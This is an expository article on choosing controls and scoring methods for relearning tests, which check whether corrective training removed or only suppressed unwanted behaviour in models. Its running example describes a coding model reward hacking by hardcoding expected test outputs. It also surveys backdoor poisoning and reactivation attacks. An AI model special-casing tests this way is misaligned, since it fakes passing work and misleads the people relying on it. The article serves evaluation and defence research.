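# Choosing baselines and controls for relearning tests of corrected language models

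## What a relearning test is and why it needs a comparison

A relearning test is an experiment on a model that learned an unwanted behaviour and then, after further training, stopped showing it. The experimenter trains the model on the behaviour again and measures how quickly it returns. A quick return may mean that the model kept something from the first time, or that any model would have learned the behaviour that quickly. To find out which, the experimenter trains another model the same way and compares the two.

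The idea of a relearning test comes from the psychology of memory. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus pointed out that a person who has forgotten a poem relearns it with fewer repetitions than the first learning took, and fewer than a similar new poem of the same length would take. He treated the work saved as a measure of what remained. When he relearned lists of nonsense syllables, he saved about a third of the original work after a day and a fifth after a month.

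### A coding model that special-cases its tests

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task its designers had in mind. In programming, the score often comes from unit tests, which are short programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. One way to cheat these tests is special-casing, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines as writing branches that detect specific test inputs and return hardcoded expected outputs. An honest but incorrect solution does not count as special-casing.

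Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trains a coding model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers that earn a reward. The model earns a reward for passing the visible tests. One problem asks for a function that returns the sum of the divisors of n, and the tests try n = 12 and n = 7. The model writes `if n == 12: return 28` and `if n == 7: return 8`, and returns zero for everything else. This code passes the tests but doesn't compute the sum. The model special-cased tests like this in 2% of problems before the training and does so in 60% afterwards. The developer notices and trains the model on honest solutions, which brings the rate back down to 2%. An experimenter then trains a copy of the corrected model to special-case tests again, and the rate passes 50% after 40 steps.

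In this example, special-casing the tests is the *target behaviour*, which the model learned, lost and is now learning again. The *corrected model* is the model that has learned and then lost this behaviour. Its weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, usually on narrower data. Each step uses a small batch of examples to calculate how the weights should change, and the *learning rate* sets the size of the change. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training, which lets an experimenter start several runs from the same state.

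*Corrective training* is fine-tuning meant to end an unwanted behaviour, and it can be short. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat for 857 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The model then gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of a set of mostly unrelated questions, counting only coherent answers. Another 107 steps on corrected medical answers reduced this to 2.4%.

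*Relearning* is training a model on the target behaviour to measure how fast the behaviour appears, and the examples used are the *relearning set*. The word is a little loose, since a comparison model given the same training is learning the behaviour for the first time. *Savings* are how much less training a model needs to reach a set level than a stated comparison does. Suppose a corrected model starts from 2% and passes 50% after 40 steps. If another model starting from 2% needs 200 steps, the corrected model has saved 160. If the other model needs 45, the saving is only 5 steps, and the corrected model's 40 steps mean almost nothing.

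### Removal and suppression

Epifano left open whether those 107 steps removed the tendency or only suppressed it. A relearning test tries to answer that question. *Removal* means what the model gained by learning the behaviour is gone from the weights. *Suppression* means the model no longer shows the behaviour, although most of what produced it is still in the weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make a similar distinction for machine unlearning, the field that tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data. In their version, removal concerns the effect of that data on the model's parameters, and suppression concerns the model's outputs.

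Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, tie removal to a reference model. Let D be the training data, F the part that the model should forget, and Θ_R a model trained from scratch on D without F. A procedure that produces the model Θ′ has approximately unlearned F if

Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ,

where 𝓛 stands for the distribution of models that a randomised training procedure yields, Dist is a chosen measure of distance (between weights or between behaviours) and τ is a tolerance. The comparison is part of the definition. Nobody can say that the influence of F has gone without some account of what a model without F is like.

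For the coding model, F would be the training episodes that rewarded special-casing. The fit is imperfect because corrective training added its own data. A corrected model would differ from Θ_R even if correction had removed every trace of special-casing, which is one reason to choose the comparison model carefully.

Observing a corrected model's behavior cannot establish whether its weights still hold what it needs to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rewrote unit tests to contradict the written task, so any pass shows a shortcut. On one set of these problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, with the same weights. A 2% cheating rate after correction is therefore compatible with weights that still hold everything needed for a 60% rate.

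Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested the point on models whose internal state he had fixed in advance. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then trained some copies to stop giving the answers while keeping their lower layers frozen, so those layers necessarily kept whatever they encoded about the cities. He compared these copies with models that had never been taught the facts, using AUROC, a statistic that is 0.5 when a score separates two groups no better than chance and 1 when it separates them perfectly. Scores based on the models' answers gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. Scores based on relearning gave 0.65 to 0.80, because after fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people, the copies with hidden knowledge improved more on the other half. Both models had under a billion parameters and each fact was a single word, so the result shows that relearning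 can detect suppression where suppression is certain, but not whether it can do so for a habit such as special-casing.

### The inference, premise by premise

For the coding model, the argument from relearning speed to a surviving trace runs as follows.

1. The corrected model passes 50% special-casing after 40 steps of relearning.
2. A model that had never learned to special-case tests would need many more steps.
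3. Nothing else about the two models, or about how the experimenter trained them, accounts for the difference.
4. So something that the model gained when it first learned to special-case tests survived correction.

A single training run establishes the 40-step figure. Large recoveries like this are common. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reported an attack that restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method it evaluated. That result applies to knowledge learned in pretraining and to unlearned models that still performed well on other tasks.

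Testing the corrected model doesn't show how many steps a model without its history would need. To find out, the experimenter has to train a comparison model, called a *never-trained control*, that had no training on the target behaviour before the test. (Unlearning papers call it a clean, retain or oracle model.) For forgotten facts, a partial substitute is to train the corrected model on some of them and test it on others, which a model that never learned them should be unable to guess. Behaviours have no such substitute, because a model that sees a few hundred examples of special-casing ought to generalise it to new problems, whatever its past.

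Comparison with a control can change how a relearning result is interpreted. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, gave each model 50 relearning updates on 20 examples. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than a model retrained without that class, while on celebrity faces every unlearned model recovered more. The recovery on digits is therefore not evidence that the forgotten class had survived, since a model with no memory of it recovered more.

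Showing that nothing else accounts for the gap also requires controls, and more of them. If the never-trained control is the checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning, it has never been rewarded for special-casing, but it has also missed all the other programming practice and all of the corrective training. If it relearns slowly, any of these differences could be the cause. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used a narrower comparison in its work on reward hacking, with control models trained in the same coding environment but with the loopholes patched. Such a model shares the hacking model's tasks and format but not its hacking, though it would still not have been through the corrective training.

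### Why speed alone proves little

Some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. The clearest demonstration comes from older work on backdoors, in which an attacker plants a pattern in some training examples so that the model gives a chosen output whenever the pattern appears. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of a standard image dataset with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the training loss, a measure of the model's error, separately for poisoned and clean images. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the data). For six, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

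None of these models had been trained on the backdoor before, so earlier learning cannot explain the speed. Li and colleagues attribute it to the task, because a backdoor adds one explicit link between a pattern and an output, while ordinary images include many hard cases. If a backdoored model were corrected and then relearned the backdoor within two epochs, that speed would not distinguish it from a fresh model.

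Special-casing is somewhat similar. Copying 28 out of a test file takes less work than computing a sum of divisors, and the trick is the same from problem to problem. This is only a loose parallel, because the backdoor experiments used image classifiers and labelled examples, while a coding model in reinforcement learning has to happen to produce the hack before any reward can strengthen it. But language models can learn to cheat on tests without earlier training in it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking raised the hack rate of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 3% to 38% on the simpler of the two *ImpossibleBench* problem sets. Models may also show some hacking before such training. On a hacking rubric from 0 to 100, Epifano scored the base model at 20.9 and a model fine-tuned on reward-hacking demonstrations at 63.5. Even a model "without the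 history" has read a great deal of other people's code, including examples of cheating.

### The rival explanations

A corrected model may relearn a behaviour quickly because the behaviour survived the correction, but there are six other possible explanations. Several can apply at once, and some can also slow relearning, which can hide the speed-up from a surviving behaviour.

1. The behaviour is easy. Any model would learn to special-case tests in about 40 steps, and the corrected model is no exception.

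2. The tasks are familiar. The corrected model has worked through thousands of programming problems with the same layout, tools and test files, and may adapt faster to anything taught in that setting. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found, for three unlearning methods, that recovery depended mainly on how closely the relearning data resembled the forgotten data in structure, and less on whether the two shared a topic. Those experiments concerned forgotten knowledge, but a coding environment has a very regular structure, and the same effect there would look just like a memory of hacking.

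3. One model learns everything faster. If the control is smaller, less capable or at an earlier point in training, it may be slow at special-casing because it is slow in general. A new behaviour of similar difficulty, which neither model has learned, would expose the difference.

4. Correction changed the model in other ways. In Kaleem's experiments one unlearning method also lowered the probability of the right answer for people whom no model had ever been taught about, by 10 to 17 nats (a logarithmic unit, in which 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000). Damage on that scale could plausibly make a model slower to learn, or easier to push in any direction. Corrective training on honest code is probably gentler, though an experimenter would have to check.

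5. The training settings favour one model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compared ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added ones, and LoRA brought the forgotten knowledge back faster. A step count therefore belongs to a particular recipe. Giving both models the same recipe is the minimum, and even then a learning rate that suits one of them may not suit the other.

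6. The relearning set supplies the information. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, which it could not have met before because its release came before the questions existed. Its accuracy rose markedly on held-out questions about other invented authors. The questions shared regularities that gave answers away, so the test was teaching what it meant to detect. A relearning set for the coding model does this by design, since every example in it demonstrates special-casing, and with enough examples the first training run stops mattering.

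## How relearning speed is scored

A relearning run produces a learning curve, which plots how often the model shows the target behaviour against how much training it has had. For the coding model, the experimenter pauses training every few steps, tests the model on the same set of held-out problems, and records the share in which it special-cases the tests. To compare two models, experimenters usually reduce each curve to a single number.

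The simplest measure is the number of training steps or examples a model needs to reach a threshold rate, such as 50%. It leaves out the rest of the learning curve. An experimenter can instead fix the amount of training, say at 40 steps, and record how far the rate has risen. This can't distinguish two models if the amount is so small that neither has moved or so large that both have finished. The initial slope, the rise per step at the start, needs the least training. But it rests on a few measurements taken while the behaviour is still rare, when a rate of 2% on 100 problems is only two problems. Summed error adds up how far the model is from fully learning the behaviour at every step. It uses the whole curve and needs no threshold, but curves with different shapes can have the same sum.

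### Savings and the model's own history

Ebbinghaus scored relearning against the learner's own first attempt. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* writes his score as

Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L,

where L is the time or number of repetitions that first learning took, and L_t is what relearning takes after a delay t. Savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as first learning did, 0.5 if it takes half as long, and 1 if the learner still knows the whole list.

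*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* reports repetition counts that can be used in the formula. Lists that took an average of 31.2 repetitions to learn took 21.3 to relearn a day later, so savings were (31.2 − 21.3) / 31.2, or 32%. Lists relearned after 31 days took an average of 29.4 repetitions to learn and 28.2 to relearn, so savings were 4%.

The formula works for syllable lists because a new list takes about the same effort to learn whenever the learner first studies it. In the replication, the lists for the seven delays took between 29.4 and 31.4 repetitions on average at first learning, with no significant difference among them. L is therefore a fair estimate of the effort a list would take on the day of the test if the learner had never seen it.

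For a model, it can be a very poor estimate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the coding model took 200 steps to pass 50% special-casing the first time. After correction it takes 40, and a never-trained control takes 50 on the same relearning set. Savings against the model's own first learning are

(200 − 40) / 200 = 80%,

and savings against the control are

(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%.

The control has no history of special-casing, yet it needs 150 fewer steps than the original training did. The corrected model's history can therefore account for only 10 of the 160 steps that the model appears to have saved.

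The model may have learned to hack slowly the first time for reasons unrelated to memory. During the original reinforcement learning, it had to find a hack by chance before it could learn from it, while a relearning set may consist of written demonstrations that each contain a hack. The learning rate, batch size and problems may also have changed. Repeating the original training recipe exactly would avoid these differences, but the model would still differ from the one first trained because it would already be familiar with the coding environment.

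### The anamnesis index

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, put the control into the score itself. They made image classifiers forget one or two classes of image, and compared each with a model trained from scratch on the remaining classes. Their anamnesis index (anamnesis means recollection) is

AIN = r_t(M_u, M_orig, α) / r_t(M_s, M_orig, α).

Here M_u is the unlearned model, M_s is the model trained from scratch without the forgotten classes, and M_orig is the original model. The function r_t counts the mini-batches, or steps, that a model needs to come within α% of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. An index near 1 means the unlearned model relearns about as slowly as the model trained without the forgotten classes. An index well below 1 suggests that the unlearned model still contains information about those classes.

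The corrected coding model takes 40 steps and the control takes 50, so the index is 0.8. The index always equals 1 minus the savings against the control, which are 0.2 here. This 0.8 is easy to confuse with the 80% savings against the model's own history, but the two mean nearly opposite things. Savings of 80% suggest that most of the original learning survived, while an index of 0.8 means that the corrected model is only slightly faster than a model with no earlier learning to retain.

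Chundawat and colleagues include the margin α because some unlearned models in their runs regained much of their accuracy within a few steps, then did not fully recover for a very long time. If relearning counted as complete only at the original accuracy, such a model would appear thoroughly unlearned. They suggest a margin of 5 to 10%. A wider margin pulls the index towards 1 regardless of what the model has kept, and a much narrower one makes the index unstable. For a coding model that special-cased tests in 60% of problems before correction, a margin of five percentage points would set the relearning threshold at 55%.

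Published values show how the ratio can go wrong. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, the better of the two unlearning methods scored 0.81 and the other 0.11. On two other networks trained on the same images, the better method scored 211 and 212. Chundawat and colleagues attribute such high values to a small denominator, because the retrained model had reached the target in a single epoch. Another model scored exactly 1, nominally perfect forgetting, although it still classified 90% of the "forgotten" images correctly, against 81% for the original model. This was probably because the unlearned and retrained models had both reached the target by the first measurement.

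Coarse measurement can also raise the index in the coding example. If the experimenter tests the models only every 25 steps, the corrected model's 40 steps and the control's 50 are both recorded as 50, and the index rises from 0.8 to 1. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rate relearning time as easy to understand but weak as an evaluation. They define it in epochs, an even coarser unit when the relearning set is large.

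### Gain after a fixed dose

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, fixed the amount of relearning and compared how far each model moved. Their ratio is

r = (retain score before − retain score after) / (unlearned score before − unlearned score after),

where the retain model is a never-trained control and the scores measure knowledge of the forgotten data. They cap the result at 1. Suppose the retain model rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and the unlearned model from 0.20 to 0.80. Then r is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, because the control gained half as much. If the unlearned model had gained only 0.1, r would be 3 and the cap would turn it into 1. The capped score therefore cannot distinguish a model that relearns at the control's speed from one that relearns far more slowly, perhaps because unlearning damaged it.

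The experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Dorna and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 1B, a small open language model, on the full dataset and then applied eight unlearning methods to a tenth of it, the 400 examples called forget10. They varied the methods' settings to produce roughly 400 unlearned models. They discarded any that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, and any that did not count as having forgotten under the metric being studied. To test relearning, they trained the remaining models for one pass through forget10 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 13 steps at their batch size of 32.

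They repeated the comparison for twelve ways of measuring what a model knows, six of which are in the table. The last column gives each metric's AUROC (0.5 is chance) for telling 30 models trained on the forgotten facts from 30 that were not.

| Metric | What it measures | Relearning score | Telling trained from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded correct answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
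| Probability | Probability of the correct answer | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs in order to complete the rest | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Exact memorisation | Share of the answer's tokens predicted exactly | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the correct answer | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Truth ratio | Preference for a correct answer over a similar wrong one | 0.43 | 0.95 |

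These scores rate the metrics, not the unlearning methods. Apart from the filtering, every row uses the same collection of unlearned models and differs only in the metric. ROUGE's score of 0.48 means that many models that looked clean by word overlap regained that overlap faster than the retain model did, so a low ROUGE score was poor evidence that the facts had gone. It does not mean that unlearning removed 48% of anything. Extraction strength scored 0.68, so a low value on that metric was better evidence. A high relearning score isn't enough on its own to make a metric reliable, since paraphrased probability scored highest, at 0.98, but was the worst of the twelve at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones.

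The facts in TOFU are very different from a habit like special-casing, but the spread from 0.43 to 0.98 still matters for any relearning test because the conclusion can depend on the measure used. An experimenter could count special-cased solutions among the model's answers, or measure the probability the model assigns to a special-cased solution written by someone else. These two measures may not rise together, so the experimenter has to choose between them before seeing the results.

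### Summed error

In the *relearning convergence delay*, Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, score the whole curve at once. Earlier unlearning papers had timed relearning in seconds, which Tran and Woo considered uninformative about how a model learns. Their definition is an integral over unlimited training, and in practice they calculate the sum

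RCD = Σ [E(t) − E*], for t from 0 to K,

where E(t) is the model's error on the forgotten data after t steps of relearning, E* is the error of a model fully trained on those data, and K is the last step. A larger total means slower relearning.

This formula has no control. In Tran and Woo's tests on image generators, the delays ran from about 507 to 538, but nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether a model that never learned the material would have scored 500 or 5,000. An experimenter can find out by training such a model on the material for the same K steps and comparing the two sums.

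The starting point also enters the score. For gradient descent (the basic training rule, which moves the weights a step downhill on the loss) with a suitable step size and a convex loss, Tran and Woo prove that

0 ≤ RCD ≤ (λ₁ / λ_d) × (L − L*).

L is the model's loss on the forgotten data before relearning, and L* is the lowest loss it can reach. The condition number, λ₁/λ_d, is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest and reflects how hard the loss is to minimise. Language models don't have convex losses, so the bound is only a guide for them. It does show that relearning can take longer either because the model learns slowly or because it starts with a high loss. Tran and Woo's unlearning method uses both effects, and one of its components is designed to raise the loss on the forgotten data.

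Their results also depended on the training rule. Their method generally gave long delays on image classifiers under plain gradient descent. On the image generators, they had to use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. With Adam, adding the full method to two existing techniques shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 for one and from 530 to 507 for the other.

### Head starts and ceilings

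A head start means that the models show the target behaviour at different rates before relearning begins. Suppose the corrected model still special-cases tests in 10% of problems and the control does so in 2%, and both gain one percentage point per step. The corrected model reaches 50% after 40 steps and the control after 48, so savings are 17% even though both learn at the same speed.

Some published scores include much larger head starts than this. In one of Chundawat and colleagues' experiments, on photographs of house numbers, the weaker unlearning method left a model with 42% accuracy on the class it was meant to forget, while the retrained model had 0%. The index was 0.15, which must be low partly because the unlearned model had less accuracy to regain.

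If a corrected model still cheats five times as often as the control, correction was incomplete, and the experimenter knew that before any relearning. The remaining cheating should be reported as a separate finding, because the relearning test is meant to detect what ordinary testing cannot. One way to keep it out of the relearning score is to count steps from the same cheating rate for both models. In the example, counting from 10% gives 40 steps for each model and the savings disappear, although by then the control has had eight steps of practice. Comparing gains also removes the savings, since both models rise 40 points in 40 steps.

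A model can also have a head start that sampling doesn't detect. Two models that produce no special-cased solutions in 500 attempts might have true rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If relearning uses reinforcement learning, the first model will receive its first reward about a hundred times sooner, and its curve will rise while the other's stays flat. Measuring the probability that each model assigns to a set of special-cased solutions can reveal this difference before training starts.

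The 100% ceiling can hide differences in relearning speed. A model that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points, so its gain may look small however fast it learns. If both models start at 2% and are at 95% after 200 steps, their gains are equal and r is 1, even if one of them reached 95% in 50 steps. Recording the rate at several doses guards against this if the early doses are small.

### When the curves cross

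Scoring with a threshold does little harm when one model stays ahead throughout, but when the curves cross, the choice of threshold can determine which model appears to relearn faster. In the constructed example below, both models start with a special-casing rate of 2%, and the experimenter measures the rate every 20 steps.

| Steps of relearning | Corrected model | Never-trained control |
|---|---|---|
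| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 30% | 10% |
| 40 | 42% | 30% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 54% | 60% |
| 100 | 57% | 70% |
| 120 | 60% | 75% |

With a threshold of 30%, the corrected model needs 20 steps and the control needs 40. The index is 0.5 and savings are 50%, so a reader would naturally conclude that the behaviour survived correction. At 50%, both need 60 steps and savings are zero. At 60%, the corrected model needs 120 steps and the control needs 80, so the index is 1.5 and savings are minus 50%. A reader who saw only the last score would conclude that correction had made the model resistant to hacking.

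Changing the score does not solve the problem. After 20 steps the corrected model has gained 28 points and the control 8, so r is about 0.29. After 60 steps r is 1. After 120 steps it would be 73/58, or 1.26, but the cap of 1 hides the reversal. The initial slope is steeper for the corrected model, at 1.4 points per step against 0.4 for the control. If error is measured as the distance from 100%, its sum over the seven rows is nearly the same for both, at 405 for the corrected model and 403 for the control.

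A corrected model could plausibly produce a curve that rises fast and then flattens. It might keep a ready-made hack that works on some problems, while its training on honest code holds the rate down on the rest. Chundawat and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in image classifiers. The early lead would then be the more direct sign of a surviving trace, and the late deficit would better reflect what correction added. That interpretation needs other evidence. An experimenter who chose the threshold after seeing the curves could also have reached any of the three verdicts, so it is safer to fix the threshold in advance and publish the full curves, with results at a low, a middle and a high threshold.

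### Runs that never reach the threshold

At a threshold of 70%, the control in the table finishes at 100 steps, but the corrected model has not finished by 120 steps. Statisticians call the corrected model's relearning time *censored* because it is known only to exceed 120 steps.

When a minority of runs have not passed the threshold by the end of training, the median number of steps is a better measure of relearning speed than the mean. Suppose an experimenter relearns the corrected model five times with different random seeds. Three runs pass the threshold, after 30, 40 and 50 steps, and two have not passed it when training ends at 200. Dropping the unfinished runs gives a mean of 40 steps, which makes relearning look quick because it leaves out every slow case. Entering them as 200 gives a mean of 104, which depends on when the experimenter stopped training. The median of all five runs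 is 50 steps, whatever value above 50 is entered for the unfinished ones.

Runs often stop at different points, which makes the median harder to find. Survival methods, which medical statisticians developed for patients who leave a trial early, handle this case. The Kaplan–Meier estimate tracks the share of runs that have not yet reached the threshold. Each time a run crosses it, the estimate multiplies that share by the fraction of runs still under observation that did not cross.

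Suppose that three of five runs cross the threshold at 30, 40 and 50 steps, a machine failure stops the fourth at 45 before it crosses, and the fifth is still below the threshold at 200. The estimated share of runs still below the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8, after 30 steps and 0.8 × 3/4, or 0.6, after 40. The interrupted run counts until step 45 and is then dropped, so two runs remain when one crosses at 50, and the share falls to 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3. The estimated median is 50 steps, the first point at which the share drops below one half. The experimenter can plot this share for the corrected model and the control and compare the two curves at any step.

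The method assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to when it would have crossed the threshold. This is usually true when a machine fails, but not when the experimenter stops a run because the model has begun to produce gibberish, since that model was probably never going to write a working hack. Counting such a run as merely slow would make a model broken by relearning look successfully corrected, so these runs need to be counted separately.

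## Models that never learned the behaviour

Several models could serve as the never-trained control for the coding model. The easiest to obtain is the copy saved just before the reinforcement learning that taught the model to special-case tests. A developer with more computing power could train a second copy without teaching it that behaviour, or retrain from scratch without the data that taught it. A network with random weights also qualifies, because it has never learned to special-case tests. These four controls can give very different savings for the same corrected model.

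### Four never-trained controls

The *parent checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved before it learned the target behaviour. It has the same architecture and pretraining (the initial training on a very large body of text) as the corrected model. It requires only storage, but it lacks the corrected model's later programming practice and corrective training.

A *sibling* starts as a copy of the parent, skips the episodes that rewarded special-casing, and then gets the same later training as the corrected model. The corrective part of that training is a sham correction, since the sibling has nothing to correct. The experimenter has to decide what replaces the skipped episodes, because without a replacement the sibling gets fewer updates than the corrected model.

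A *retrained model* starts from new random weights and goes through the full training recipe without the offending data. It is the reference model Θ_R in Yoon, Jun and No's definition of unlearning. Of the trained controls, only this one can exclude something the corrected model learned in pretraining. Its weights share no history with the corrected model's, so some of the gap between the two models may come from the random starting weights or the order of the data. An experimenter needs several retrained models to estimate how large that part is.

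A *randomly initialised network* shares only its architecture with the corrected model, so it has to learn to write code before it can write code that cheats.

In the invented example below, the corrected model passes 50% special-casing after 40 steps of relearning.

| Control | What it shares with the corrected model | Steps to 50% | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Architecture, pretraining, starting weights | 90 | 56% |
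| Sibling | All of these, plus the later training | 50 | 20% |
| Retrained model | Architecture, recipe, all data except the offending part | 55 | 27% |
| Randomly initialised network | Architecture | 20,000 | 99.8% |

The sibling needs 40 fewer steps than the parent, although neither has learned to special-case tests. That difference comes from the later training, and an experimenter who had only the parent would mistake it for a trace of the hacking. The experimenter could also miss a real trace. If training on honest code makes any model slower to take up hacking, a corrected model may relearn no faster than its parent even though part of the hack survived.

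The random network spends nearly all of its 20,000 steps learning to program, so the corrected model usually looks extremely fast at relearning by comparison, whether or not it kept any of the behaviour. The exceptions are behaviours so simple that a new network learns them almost at once, like the backdoors that Li, Koren and colleagues planted in image classifiers.

### Backdoors that came back

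*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared corrected image classifiers with a clean model trained without the backdoor. The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor, each with its own trigger pattern, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. In their main setting, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, this rate was between 96% and 100% before correction. Five existing purification methods, which try to remove a backdoor from a trained network, brought it below 6%.

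Min and colleagues then trained each purified model for five epochs on 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these carried the trigger and the wrong label, and the rest were ordinary images included to keep the classifier accurate. On average across their experiments, attack success recovered by about 82% for ANP, which prunes neurons, and 85% for FST, which fine-tunes the network. The table gives the attack success rates before and after this relearning in the main setting, with the number of triggered images in brackets.

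| Model | BadNet (5) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Clean model | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |

The clean model is the baseline for interpreting the first two rows. One image with the Blended trigger, a faint layer of noise, raised attack success to 8% in the clean model, 55% in the model purified with ANP and almost 100% in the model purified with FST. The purified models had evidently kept something that the clean model never learned.

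The clean model's attack success stayed low partly because Min and colleagues used only five BadNet images. They report that ten would have raised it significantly. Using a small dose is a sensible way to look for a surviving trace, since a large rise in the corrected model is hard to attribute to easy learning when the same dose barely affects the control. An experimenter working on reward hacking could set the dose the same way, by finding how many hacking demonstrations it takes to raise the control's hacking rate and staying below that number.

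A clean model is a useful control even without relearning. Min and colleagues also trained a small network to make slight changes to an image that would reactivate the backdoor in a purified model without altering the model's weights. Their original version worked on purified models, but it also fooled a clean model, so its success was not evidence that a backdoor had survived. They added a penalty for fooling an exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. The revised attack raised success on purified models by 66% on average and left clean models largely unaffected, as the penalty was intended to do.

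The models still differ in that the clean one had not been purified, and purification by pruning or fine-tuning might make any network easier to poison. Applying the same purification to a clean model would test this.

### Removal or counter-training

Exact purification assumes the defender knows the real trigger. For this, Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model for 20 epochs on a set in which 10% of the images carried the trigger but had their correct labels. Although the model had once learned the backdoor almost perfectly, its attack success after relearning was only between 0.4% and 4.9%, and for two of the four backdoors it was lower than the clean model's.

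It is tempting to conclude that exact purification removed the backdoor, and Min and colleagues have some evidence from the weights. They mixed the backdoored weights W₀ with the purified weights W₁ according to

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁,

and measured the backdoor at each value of t from 0 to 1. With the other purification methods, attack success passed 20% in mixtures that were more than half backdoored model. With exact purification it stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Exact purification had therefore moved the network further from its backdoored state along this line.

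Strong training against the backdoor would also move the weights a long way. Exact purification repeatedly shows the network the trigger with the correct label, which teaches it to ignore the trigger. The clean model had no such training. When the purified model is retrained on a few mislabelled images, what it learned during purification could slow relearning enough to cancel out the speed-up from a surviving trace. It would then relearn about as slowly as a clean model without having lost the backdoor.

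BTI purifies a model with triggers reconstructed from that model, because a defender usually doesn't have the real ones. After relearning, the backdoor's attack success rate was between 69% and 100%. Min and colleagues' own method, PAM, used the same reconstructed triggers but calculated each update at a point shifted back towards the backdoored weights, which pushed the final model further away from them. With PAM, the rate after relearning was between 3% and 8%. So the corrective examples alone did not determine whether the backdoor came back quickly. How far the weights moved seems to have mattered too. But PAM still trained the network to ignore something close to the trigger, so its results don't distinguish removal from counter-training either.

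One to ten triggered images would also be too few to distinguish a model with a weak trace of the backdoor from a model with none, because the trigger would almost never work in either. An experimenter could give a clean model the same purification treatment and then raise the number of triggered images for both models until one showed the backdoor behaviour. If the formerly backdoored model needed far fewer images, some of the backdoor had survived.

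Corrective training for reward hacking may resemble exact purification more than pruning. If the developer trains the coding model on honest solutions to the problems it used to cheat on, the training repeatedly pairs what used to trigger cheating with the right answer. Slow relearning on those problems would then be weak evidence that the training removed the behaviour. Problems that the corrective training did not cover would make a better test, as BTI's approximate triggers suggest.

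### Equal outputs and unequal relearning

The corrected model and its control can relearn at different speeds even when an experimenter tries to make the comparison fairer by choosing a control that behaves exactly like the corrected model before relearning starts. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed this using distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher.

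They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half English and half Korean. Their control, which they call the oracle, had the same architecture but was trained on only the billion English tokens. They then distilled the oracle into two students. One started from the reference model's weights, so it had already learned Korean, and the other started from random weights. They trained both students until their output probabilities on English and Korean text almost matched the oracle's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

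Lee and colleagues then trained the two students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, and tested them every five steps. They repeated the run at ten learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. At every learning rate, the student that started from the reference model learned Korean faster than the other two. The student that started from random weights learned it about as fast as the oracle.

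The same pattern appeared in a 300-million-parameter model that had learned arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the skills to forget. The Korean oracle had only half as much pretraining as the reference model, which might have made it learn more slowly in general. But the arithmetic oracle trained for the same 1,000 steps as its reference model, with English text in place of the multiplication and division problems, and it was still slower.

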